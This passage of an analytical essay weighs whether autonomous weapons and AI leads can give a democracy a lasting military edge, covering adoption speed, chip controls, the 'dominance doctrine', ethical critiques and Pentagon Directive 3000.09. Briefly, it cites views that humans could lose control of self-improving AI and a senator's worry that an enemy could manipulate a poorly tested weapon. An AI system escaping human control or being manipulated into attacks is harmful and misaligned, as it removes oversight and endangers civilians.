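His production and cost figures are also mostly about cheap drones, whether a person or software chooses their targets. A Shahed that flies to fixed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon. The figures show how quickly rivals can acquire the hardware for autonomous weapons. On software, Scharre points out that Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only a few months. One reason is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets Chinese companies benefit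 from American research without having as many advanced chips.

Scharre thinks the United States can remain the world's leading military power if it adopts new technology faster, although its purchasing rules and the armed services' cultures stand in the way. But he expects it to have at best a small lead in a constant competition, which is much less than the "generational advantage" that the leaders of Project Agincourt promised.

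### How a follower can field a weapon first

A little arithmetic shows how an army can get a technology first and still field it last. Suppose that a leading state obtains new targeting software today and a rival obtains something equivalent some months later. Each must then test the software, fit it to weapons, write doctrine and train crews. The leader's head start in the field is:

head start = follower's delay in getting the technology + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

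In a hypothetical case, the follower gets the software 6 months after the leader but needs only 12 months to adopt it, while the leader needs 24. The follower fields its weapon at month 18 and the leader at month 24, so the leader's head start is 6 + 12 − 24 = −6 months.

The leader could field the software at the same time as its rival by cutting its own adoption time to 18 months, or by keeping the software from its rival for 12 months instead of 6. Scharre wants the United States to do both. He suggests that tighter controls could extend a three-month lead in AI to 18 months. If neither side's adoption time changed, an 18-month delay would give the leader a six-month head start. But the follower may also be the slower adopter, as the Soviet and Chinese navies were with carriers, and then even a short delay in getting the technology could lead to a long delay in fielding it.

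Armies also replace their software repeatedly. Suppose the leader fields each new version three months before its rival. If new versions arrive once a year, the leader has better software for three months a year. If they arrive every two months, the leader is always one or two versions ahead. A few months' lead is therefore worth more when technology changes quickly, but only to an army that can absorb the changes that quickly. Such an army could hold a lasting advantage even if its rivals copied every version.

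### Countermeasures

A rival that can counter a weapon may not need to copy it. In the late nineteenth century, the Jeune École, a group of French naval thinkers, expected small, fast and cheap torpedo boats to make large warships too vulnerable to use, which would have hurt Britain most. Navies responded with nets, bulges on their hulls and fast-firing guns, and built small, fast destroyers to hunt the torpedo boats. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* uses this history to warn against confident predictions that autonomous drones will favour weaker forces.

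The effect of countermeasures depends on who can afford them. If the only good defence against a swarm is a large laser, a regular army can field one but an insurgent group probably cannot. If no defence works well, insurgents might drive foreign troops out of exposed bases. A rich army also gains less from its larger budget if twenty drones are not much more useful than two. But it could use cheap autonomous drones to watch roads and smuggling routes, where a mistake would do less harm than in an attack. The article makes no forecast, and it notes that some weapons, such as American submarines carrying nuclear missiles, have stayed ahead of countermeasures for a long time.

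Autonomy is partly a countermeasure to jamming. Defenders can respond with decoys, smoke and camouflage that confuse a drone's software, and programmers can then train the software to recognise these tricks. Each step may give one side an advantage until the other responds. The state that updates its weapons fastest will probably gain the most, and it may not be the state that first let its weapons choose targets.

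### Can complexity protect a lead?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to catch up easily through imitation, reverse engineering or cyber espionage. The F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts. Some parts of advanced weapons have no commercial supplier, and making them depends on classified information. Stolen drawings also don't give a rival the experience of the engineers who made the parts work together.

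This is a good reason to expect a long lead in stealthy autonomous combat jets, or in networks that link swarms with satellites and submarines. It is a much weaker reason to expect one in small drones with a camera, a modest chip and software that recognises tanks. Much of the military case for autonomy depends on using weapons in large numbers, so they have to be cheap and simple, which also makes them easier to copy. Hegseth's "high-low mix" could therefore give the United States a fairly durable advantage in expensive weapons and a brief one in cheap weapons.

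Complexity could also lie in the industry behind the weapons. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies do not naturally level the balance of power. In their view, an army needs more than a generator to adopt electricity. It also needs electricians, suppliers and new ways of working across many units, and it draws most of these from the civilian economy. States with a broad industrial base in a technology should therefore keep an advantage, even when everyone has access to the basic inventions.

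Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. Russia first used electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, before any other country, but its electrical industry was weak and relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, became very good at wireless communication and intercepting German signals.

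Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, so poverty or a backward military culture is less likely to explain its failure with electricity. This is a sensible check, but comparing two countries and two technologies cannot rule out every other cause.

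If Ding and Dafoe are right, the United States might keep a military advantage from AI for decades. But the advantage would come from many improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing, and they think the debate pays too much attention to autonomous weapons. They also expected the main effects to come slowly. If AI followed the same timetable as electricity, its long period of development would last until around the 2050s. That now looks too slow for some uses, since over a million people in the American defence establishment have already used AI models, according to Scharre. But Ding and Dafoe's theory is mainly about reorganising an army around AI, which is harder than using a model.

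### Could a lead in AI grow instead?

Some people expect a small lead in advanced AI to become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers. The state with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, and its lead grows. It uses the lead to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces, missile defences that stop any surviving missiles, and vast drone swarms. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with few losses of its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper quotes, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

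Rapid progress alone is not enough for this. Suppose that, on some measure, the ability of both sides' AI doubles at a steady rate, and the follower stays a fixed number of months behind. The leader's AI is then always better by the same factor:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If ability doubles every twelve months, the leader's AI is about 1.19 times (2^(3/12)) as good as that of a follower three months behind. If ability doubles every three months, it is twice as good. For this ratio to keep growing, either progress must keep accelerating or the follower must fall further behind. According to the doctrine, both would happen because the better AI would do better research.

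Horowitz doubted in 2018 that any country would get far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others caught up. In his later interview, he argued that the economic rewards would keep many companies competing, making the race "a marathon rather than a sprint". The dominance doctrine also depends on people being able to control the AI that gives them their lead. Others who expect equally rapid progress think humanity would lose control of that AI, leaving no state with the advantage.

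According to Scharre, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by three months. By that estimate, followers were still close behind, but a single estimate cannot show whether the gap is growing, as the doctrine predicts it will once AI does most AI research.

A military can get a model without spies if the developer has put it online. If a state takes two years to adopt such software, a three-month lead in the underlying model gives it little protection.

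This is weaker evidence about the future, because leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. Scharre reports that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed releasing their latest models for fear that people would use them for cyberattacks. If AI research began to accelerate inside one company, outsiders might not notice at first. Followers also rely partly on distillation, which gets harder when a leader keeps its best models private. Scharre expects restricted releases to slow the spread of AI but not stop it. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the best AI cyber capabilities of April 2026 would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

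A lead in AI models would also have to become a lead in weapons. Even a very good interceptor design needs a factory, tests and trained crews. Those who expect a decisive lead reply that AI would automate much of industry and so speed up these steps too. If it did, the leader might field new weapons in months instead of years, and a small lead in AI could produce a large lead in deployed weapons. Their argument therefore depends on AI speeding up production and military organisation as well as research.

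### What chip controls can protect

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China partly to preserve its lead. Scharre supports these controls even though he thinks American and Chinese models are nearly equal. Running AI at scale takes many chips, and he compares computing power today with manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two armies had equally good software for analysing intelligence, the one with ten times the computing power could analyse far more video or prepare many more plans. Computing power would also matter if a lead in AI research began to compound.

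Chip controls do much less to keep autonomous weapons from spreading. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. They report that Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200, Nvidia's high-end data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. For this kind of weapon, good pictures of the target may be harder to get than chips.

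The controls have not stopped China from training strong general models either. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek trained advanced models on chips that the export rules allowed. The rules have also changed with American politics. In December 2025, the Trump administration authorised sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, though Scharre reported that none had been transferred by April 2026.

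Tighter controls could slow China's use of large models for planning and intelligence, and perhaps its AI research. But they would do little to stop China, or a much poorer state, from building a drone that can recognise a tank and attack it without human approval.

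## The case that weapons beyond human control cannot defend democratic values

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons gave a democracy a lasting advantage. They include philosophers, human rights lawyers, religious writers and the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres. Put together from several of these critics, the argument has four steps:

1. Democratic values include limits on whom the state may kill, and the principle that some person answers for it when the state breaks those limits.
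2. Force defends these values only if it stays within them.
3. A weapon that no person controls can neither recognise the limits nor answer for breaking them.
4. Such a weapon may therefore defend a democracy's territory, but it cannot defend its values.

The strong version of this claim is that weapons beyond human control can never serve democratic values, however good the software becomes. The weak version is that they cannot do so under present conditions, for example because the software is too unpredictable or the law has no good way to assign blame. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a strong claim about dignity that would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes only a weak claim. He examines three well-known arguments against autonomous weapons, including one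 of his own, and finds that none shows the weapons to be repugnant in themselves. But he thinks they are currently too unpredictable to use in most places where states fight.

### Why a rifle is different

Critics argue that autonomous weapons differ from the rifles soldiers have used to defend democracies. A rifle has no values, but it also does not choose whom to shoot. Andrew Walker, an ethicist at a Southern Baptist seminary, makes this point in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026). He updates the slogan that people, not guns, kill people, writing that soldiers, not AI, should kill enemies. He accepts software that identifies targets, but not software that authorises the killing.

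The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks an autonomous weapon does not choose, because it only carries out targeting rules that people have programmed. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, calls this true but incomplete. Developers must also train an AI system, and they update it often, which makes it hard to verify how it will behave.

It may not matter whether the software "really" chooses its targets. A soldier who shoots someone has judged that this man, at this moment, is a lawful target. When a commander releases a weapon to hunt enemy soldiers in a valley for six hours, nobody makes that judgement about any particular person it kills, so the commander's judgement beforehand has to take its place.

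Whether it can do so depends on what "no person controls" means in step 3. If it means only that nobody approves each attack, the commander may know the valley, the enemy and the weapon well enough to respect the limits in advance, as a ship's captain does with a Phalanx gun. Step 3 is much more plausible if nobody can predict or stop the weapon, or if it pursues a goal its commanders did not intend.

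### Recognising the limits

To stay within the limits on killing, a weapon would have to recognise when they apply in unfamiliar situations. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) gives examples of how hard this can be. A man may be holding a rifle or a folded umbrella, and in some countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour. A badly wounded soldier lying apart from his unit can look like one waiting in ambush. A warship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat is no longer a threat, but its radar profile may not have changed. Sparrow thought that judging such cases would take human-level intelligence. His examples show that the task is difficult, but AI has improved a great deal since 2016, so they don't show that no machine could ever do it.

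A commander's judgement of proportionality may also be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) adds that the commander has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions of how the weapon will respond to what it finds. It concludes that deciding to deploy such a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack.

People also disagree about how reliable the weapon must be. The roboticist Ronald Arkin compares it with the average soldier, but Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We can expect soldiers to comply fully with the law because they are free to, even if they seldom manage it. This argument is persuasive about a single soldier, but less so about a general who must send either soldiers or machines and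 knows that both will sometimes kill unlawfully. The general has a strong reason to send whichever will kill fewer civilians.

Sparrow also does not think that civilians' preferences settle the matter. He discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Even if they did, they were choosing between two threats to their lives, probably without having done anything to cause the conflict. He regards such consent as coerced.

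The American government funds a programme, ASIMOV, to measure how ethically difficult an autonomous weapon's tasks are and how ready the weapon is to perform them. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), the theologian Charles Camosy objects that just war theory requires a human to make such judgements. He does not explain why a machine that reached the same judgements would be inadequate. The most likely reason is that people are entitled to a certain kind of treatment whatever the result, an idea that underlies the argument from dignity.

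### The dignity version

In this version of the argument, it is wrong for a process that cannot understand what a life is to kill a person. Guterres called machines that kill without human control "morally repugnant" in a United Nations message of May 2025 and again in July 2026, as Common Dreams reported. Human Rights Watch argues that such machines violate dignity because they cannot value a human life, have no compassion to restrain them, and reduce people to data points.

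Sparrow develops the idea from an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. When a soldier checks whether someone is a combatant, he acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine does the checking, it seems that nobody acknowledges this or decides whether the target should live or die.

But Sparrow also sees a problem with this reasoning, because we could regard the robot as a tool that an officer uses to kill people. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually does not know who will die, and someone who lays a mine cannot know, because nothing has yet determined who will step on it. If these people can still respect their victims' humanity in Nagel's sense, then so can a commander who releases a robot.

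Leveringhaus makes a similar comparison with artillery. A person decides that an autonomous weapon will attack enemy combatants, and the weapon only selects which ones. A mortar crew leaves that selection to chance and kills whichever soldier is where the shell lands. The people who kill may not be thinking about the value of life either. In the Kosovo war, NATO's bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets.

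This objection seriously weakens the strong claim. Anyone who believes that killing without recognising the victim always violates dignity must also condemn artillery and much of modern warfare. A pacifist could accept that, but few democratic governments would. A critic could object specifically to identifying people by heat, weight or sound, which Human Rights Watch calls "digital dehumanization", but a mortar crew takes even less account of whom its shells hit. Dignity also does not obviously support a special ban on weapons that target people, since a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews without recognising them.

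Critics can answer a comparison with landmines more easily than one with artillery, which hardly anyone wants to ban. In 2024, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril asked where the moral high ground was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. Camosy replies that people came to see landmines as an atrocity and used diplomacy to address them, so the comparison may count against autonomous weapons as well as landmines.

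Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to find an objection that applies only to autonomous weapons. They imagined a soldier who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent to the harm he does. If it is wrong to send him into battle because he cannot act for moral reasons, they argued, it is also wrong to send a machine. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that self-driving cars also sometimes make life-and-death decisions, and few people want to ban them. The comparison shows that a machine's inability to act for moral reasons does not by itself make it wrong to trust it with people's lives, although the cases differ because a car's designers want it to harm nobody.

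Sparrow therefore argues instead that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for the enemy's humanity, much as mutilating his corpse does. Mutilation causes the dead no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill expresses contempt because most people already see it that way.

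Surveys provide some evidence of public opposition to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey in which 56 per cent of 1,002 people from 54 countries opposed them. In a 2013 survey, 68 per cent of Americans with an opinion were opposed, as were 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel. More recently, Camosy reported that 75 per cent of Americans support a bill like one now before Congress that would require meaningful human control.

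Sparrow considers public revulsion enough to justify working towards a treaty, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics. Conventions can also change, so this argument cannot show that autonomous weapons could never serve democratic values. The argument better supports the weak claim, because a democracy's values are partly the values its citizens hold. If most citizens think a way of killing is degrading, their government cannot easily claim to use it in defence of their values.

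### The accountability version

A second version concerns accountability. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016, and again in a 2025 report, that courts would often be unable to fairly hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The weapon has no criminal intent and cannot be punished. The law holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a commander may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, or to stop it once communications fail, and cannot punish it.

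The engineers and the manufacturer probably did not intend the killing either. American law generally protects military contractors from lawsuits over a weapon's design if they followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. Many victims could not afford to sue. A government could compensate them without requiring proof of fault, but Human Rights Watch thinks they are also owed an acknowledgement that someone wronged them. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the two organisations shared the concern about accountability.

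One reply is that a commander can be held responsible for a weapon he chose to release. Leveringhaus points out that commanders know an autonomous weapon may behave unexpectedly, and that releasing it imposes this risk on everyone nearby. Suppose a commander releases 1,000 drones after tests suggest that one in 500 will attack a civilian vehicle. He cannot know which vehicles they will hit, but he should expect about two attacks, and he can be held responsible for accepting that risk. If nobody has tested the drones, he can be held responsible for releasing them anyway.

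Human Rights Watch's case against relying on commanders also depends partly on treating the weapon as a subordinate. If the weapon is a tool, the law on subordinates' crimes does not apply, and a court should ask whether the commander used the tool lawfully. Human Rights Watch replies that commanders would be directly responsible only if they released the weapon intending to commit a crime. Careless commanders would then escape direct responsibility, but a legislature could close this gap by making it a crime to release a weapon recklessly.

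It is harder to know what to do when everyone acted reasonably. Suppose civilians start covering their cars with a cheap tarpaulin that the software mistakes for military camouflage, and the 1,000 drones destroy 40 civilian cars instead of two. Perhaps nobody can be blamed for failing to foresee this. But the same can happen with ordinary weapons, as when an artillery officer takes every reasonable precaution and a shell still lands on a school. Autonomous weapons would make such cases more common if their behaviour is less predictable, or if one software error affects a thousand weapons at once.

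Leveringhaus adds that the state can still take responsibility. The United States did so for killings it had not ordered when it paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians. But Bales could also be charged with murder, so the example does not show that compensation is enough when there is nobody to blame.

The accountability version therefore supports the weak claim more than the strong one. Sparrow earlier argued that autonomous weapons would make it hard to hold anyone responsible, but in *Robots and Respect* he suspected that this argument applied only to machines with more agency than some of those in development. The size of this accountability gap depends on how predictable the weapons are and what the law requires, both of which can change.

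### The character version

Some critics worry most that a democracy that uses these weapons would become more like its enemy. Camosy recalls that German soldiers near the end of the Second World War wanted to be captured by the Americans rather than the Russians, because they expected the Americans to respect their dignity. He wants the United States to remain that kind of country, even at some military cost.

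Renic and Schwarz describe how the change might happen. Systematic killing requires people to sort others into categories, and individuals then have little chance to show that they have been put in the wrong one. In the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised his sweeps of the countryside like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. His troops also cleared out women and children because they could help sustain the guerrillas.

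Renic and Schwarz argue that such systems affect the killers too. Orders relieve them of responsibility, the work becomes routine, and they stop seeing their targets as human. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) applies similar ideas, from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, to "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

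However, Kitchener's soldiers did all this without autonomous weapons, to carry out a policy of clearing the population. The history is good evidence that systematic methods help a government commit atrocities it already intends, but much weaker evidence that they lead a government to form such intentions. Renic and Schwarz accept that not all systematic warfare is objectionable, and the laws of war are an attempt to make soldiers' conduct more uniform. A navy could probably use autonomous weapons against submarines for years without treating its prisoners any worse.

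The evidence about individual soldiers is also mixed. Walker fears that leaving the decision to a machine will deaden people's consciences, and he cites studies of moral injury among drone operators. But an operator who suffers moral injury is still troubled by killing. A better test would be whether people who release autonomous weapons are less troubled by it than drone operators are.

Leveringhaus makes a more modest argument about what human soldiers contribute. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they are allowed to kill, out of mercy. An autonomous weapon will attack any target it finds that fits its instructions. Leveringhaus thinks something valuable is lost when nobody can reconsider a decision to kill, even if the attack violates no rights. In his view, it does not violate the enemy soldier's rights, because combatants have no right against attack by the other side. He thinks supporters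 of autonomous weapons must show a large humanitarian benefit to justify the loss, and he accepts that using them could be right if they saved enough lives.

### When democracies fight by means they later condemn

There is a historical objection to step 2 of the argument. Camosy condemns the bombing of Dresden and Hiroshima but accepts that these attacks achieved a military goal. Britain and the United States remained democracies after the Second World War. Democratic institutions can therefore survive a war in which their defenders violate democratic values.

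"Defending" a value can mean protecting the people and institutions that live by it, or acting on it. If it means protecting them, step 2 is false, because a state can protect its courts and elections by unjust means. Step 2 is close to true by definition if defending a value means acting on it, but then the argument can show only that a state fails to act on its values when it uses these weapons, even if they save its democracy. This objection applies to both the weak and the strong claim, because it does not depend on how good the software is.

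The remaining part of the conclusion still matters to a state that says it is fighting for human rights. But step 4 treats territory and values as more separate than they are. Camosy acknowledges that the United States may lose ground to Russia, China or armed groups if it gives up autonomous weapons. It could perhaps lose some influence abroad without serious harm, but a country facing occupation might lose its elections, courts and free press along with its territory.

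In *Killing with Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay written before 2020, West Point scholars Korpela and Saxon use the Second World War to argue for an exception. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", in which a nation that respects rights is close to destruction by a murderous regime. Walzer thought Britain faced such an emergency early in the war and could then permissibly bomb German cities. Korpela and Saxon think a nation facing imminent defeat by such a regime's autonomous weapons might similarly be justified in removing human control from its own weapons. Those weapons would still have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and use proportionate force, so this would be a much smaller violation than bombing cities.

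A reader replied under the essay that a state decides for itself when it is in a supreme emergency, and would probably decide too early. Britain also kept bombing German civilians after about early 1943, when, according to the reader, Germany no longer threatened its survival. Korpela and Saxon's proposal makes this problem worse, because an army would have to build the weapons and train with them before the emergency. After years of training, its commanders might be tempted to use them in a war that did not threaten the country's survival.

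### What the weaker claim rests on

Leveringhaus thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to robots that target people. Machines are bad at telling soldiers from civilians, so he expects armies to build weapons that attack tanks, radars and submarines instead. These weapons can still kill people by accident. An autonomous submarine might misidentify a boat full of refugees as an enemy vessel. A robot that learns from experience might classify all children as threats after one child throws a stone at it. Soldiers make terrible mistakes too, but a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than one soldier. He therefore considers it reckless to use such weapons in most of the places where states have fought over the past 25 years.

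He also worries that a hidden submarine that does not communicate may be hard to recall when a war ends, and that it could remain much readier to fight than a landmine or an unexploded shell. Autonomous weapons would also suit secret attacks, since they could enter another country without sending or receiving signals. This secrecy matters especially in a democracy, where the government has to answer to citizens who may never learn that an attack took place.

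These objections are stronger for some weapons and settings than for others. Sparrow accepts that there are few civilians under the sea, and that tanks and aircraft are fairly easy to tell apart from civilian objects. He thinks autonomous weapons might be more reliable than people in such settings, although recognising an enemy who has surrendered would still be difficult. An autonomous torpedo that searches a closed area of ocean during a declared war, and shuts itself down after two days, would avoid most of Leveringhaus's concerns. The admiral who ordered its release could be held responsible for it. The weak claim is therefore much less convincing for this torpedo than for an armed drone searching for fighters in a city.

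Human Rights Watch replies that armies rarely keep a weapon to the cases that first justified it. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that an army could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in a desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, including Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is a good reason to doubt a government's promise to use autonomous weapons only at sea. But those armies were operating under weak rules, and stricter limits on autonomous weapons might still hold.

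## The case for autonomy within limits set by people

Some people judge each autonomous weapon by where it acts, what it attacks and who sets its limits, rather than judging all such weapons as a class. They would probably allow an autonomous torpedo in a closed area of ocean but forbid an armed drone that hunts fighters in a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of scholars who campaign for arms control of robots, proposed giving up the search for a single rule for all weapons. They thought a mild form of human control might be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons that operate only in very limited surroundings.

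In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt set three conditions for using autonomy ethically. The designers must have sound moral aims, such as reducing harm to bystanders. The technology must be good enough to achieve those aims, and the decision to deploy it must follow the rules of just war. The last condition matters a great deal because a commander has to judge an attack before knowing exactly what the weapon will hit.

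### Judging an attack before launch

Horowitz's office in the Pentagon rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that the phrase "in the loop" suggests a person constantly supervises the weapon, which isn't true even of ordinary guided weapons. He places human judgement earlier, when a commander decides to authorise force and an operator decides to launch a particular weapon.

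Horowitz tests this on four weapons. The crew of a Phalanx gun switches it to automatic mode when more missiles are coming than a person can track. A future air-to-air missile might search for its own target after launch, with nobody able to overrule it, but a commander would have authorised the attack and a pilot would have fired the missile. A future uncrewed aircraft might fly a whole mission against enemy bombers on a commander's authority. The hardest case is an autonomous tank, which would meet so many kinds of target and terrain that he expects it to need close supervision and a narrow mission. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

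A commander can reduce mistaken attacks by limiting what an autonomous weapon may do. For example, the commander might send drones against armoured vehicles on a 15-kilometre stretch of road, for three hours, with a maximum of six attacks. The limit on target type means the software has to recognise only tanks and similar vehicles, which is easier than telling fighters from civilians. The limit on area lets staff check whether villagers have left and whether friendly units will pass through. The cap on attacks means that faulty software can destroy at most six wrong vehicles. CNAS (2016), the think tank where Scharre works, argued more generally that people must limit autonomy so that failures do not become catastrophes.

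The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge gets out of date. Imagine a 5 per cent chance in each hour that civilians will come onto the road, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that they will have come at some point in *h* hours is:

chance = 1 − 0.95^h

That gives 5 per cent after one hour, 26 per cent after six and 71 per cent after a day. A commander who could responsibly release the drones for an hour might be reckless to release them for a day. In an empty stretch of sea the hourly chance could be so low that a much longer mission would carry less risk.

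### Hold, tight and free

Armies already use three orders to adjust how freely air-defence crews may fire. In an article for Blaze Media (2026), Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed extending these orders to autonomous weapons. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

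Thibeau contrasts the Taiwan Strait with downtown Tehran. He would let commanders order weapons tight or even weapons free in a declared combat zone at sea with little civilian traffic, where warships are large and distinctive and enemy missiles may arrive faster than a person can react. In a city, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he would require weapons hold, with a person authorising every attack. He wants the armed forces to write this into doctrine, so that commanders can give the most permissive orders only where it is easy to tell targets from everything else.

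The orders need some adjustment for autonomous weapons. A "weapons free" order lets a crew fire at a ship it cannot identify, but the Taiwan Strait is normally one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and in the first days of a war an unidentified ship might be a merchant vessel trying to leave. Attackers also have a legal duty to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military. A "weapons tight" order is therefore more defensible for a weapon that hunts ships, at least until neutral traffic has gone.

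Weapons tight raises a problem because software identifies a warship by giving it a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be. If an engineer made that choice years earlier, the commander who orders weapons tight may not know how strict the order is. Weapons hold is simpler, because its exception for self-defence exists to protect the crew, and an army could drop it for a robot, which has no life to protect. A person would then authorise every attack, so the robot would no longer be acting as an autonomous weapon.

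Thibeau's best argument is about responsibility. A control order is a decision "with a name and an owner", so a court or a superior knows whom to question when the order was wrong. He adds that anyone who distrusts commanders to set these orders for machines should also distrust them to do so for people. But an air-defence crew under a "weapons free" order can still hesitate over a radar track that looks like an airliner. When software replaces the crew, that last check disappears, and the commander's order has to be right more often.

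### What the Pentagon's directive requires

US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons already includes parts of this approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), weapons must be tested in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or get further input from an operator. A weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. Operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and controls they can readily understand.

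Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Horowitz notes that weapons defending ships and bases are exempt from this review, as are non-lethal systems. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

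The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz says his office left those words out on purpose. The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A person must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not have to steer it.

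Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as vague in 2023 as it had been in 2012. Flexibility suits a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a tank, but if no document states what level of judgement is appropriate in each setting, an outsider can hardly show that a commander exercised too little. Thibeau's proposal would tie each setting to a named order, which would reduce this problem without imposing one rule on every weapon.

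### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for a review every year. It told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to fielding AI, but also to make sure that military AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them as needed. Under a strict reading, a drone that jamming has cut off from its operators is not controllable, even though jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. The new directive would have to resolve this conflict, perhaps by counting limits set before launch as a form of control.

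Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, called the deadline tight. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried, and warned in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from turning a host country against American bases by manipulating a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

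As of early December, three months after the deadline, no new version of the directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the press learned of the change only in June. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may hear of a new version before the public does.

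Congress may also write some of the existing rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a defence bill would require human judgement and enact some of the directive's testing rules. The bill does not describe that judgement, so the phrase would remain vague but become harder to repeal.

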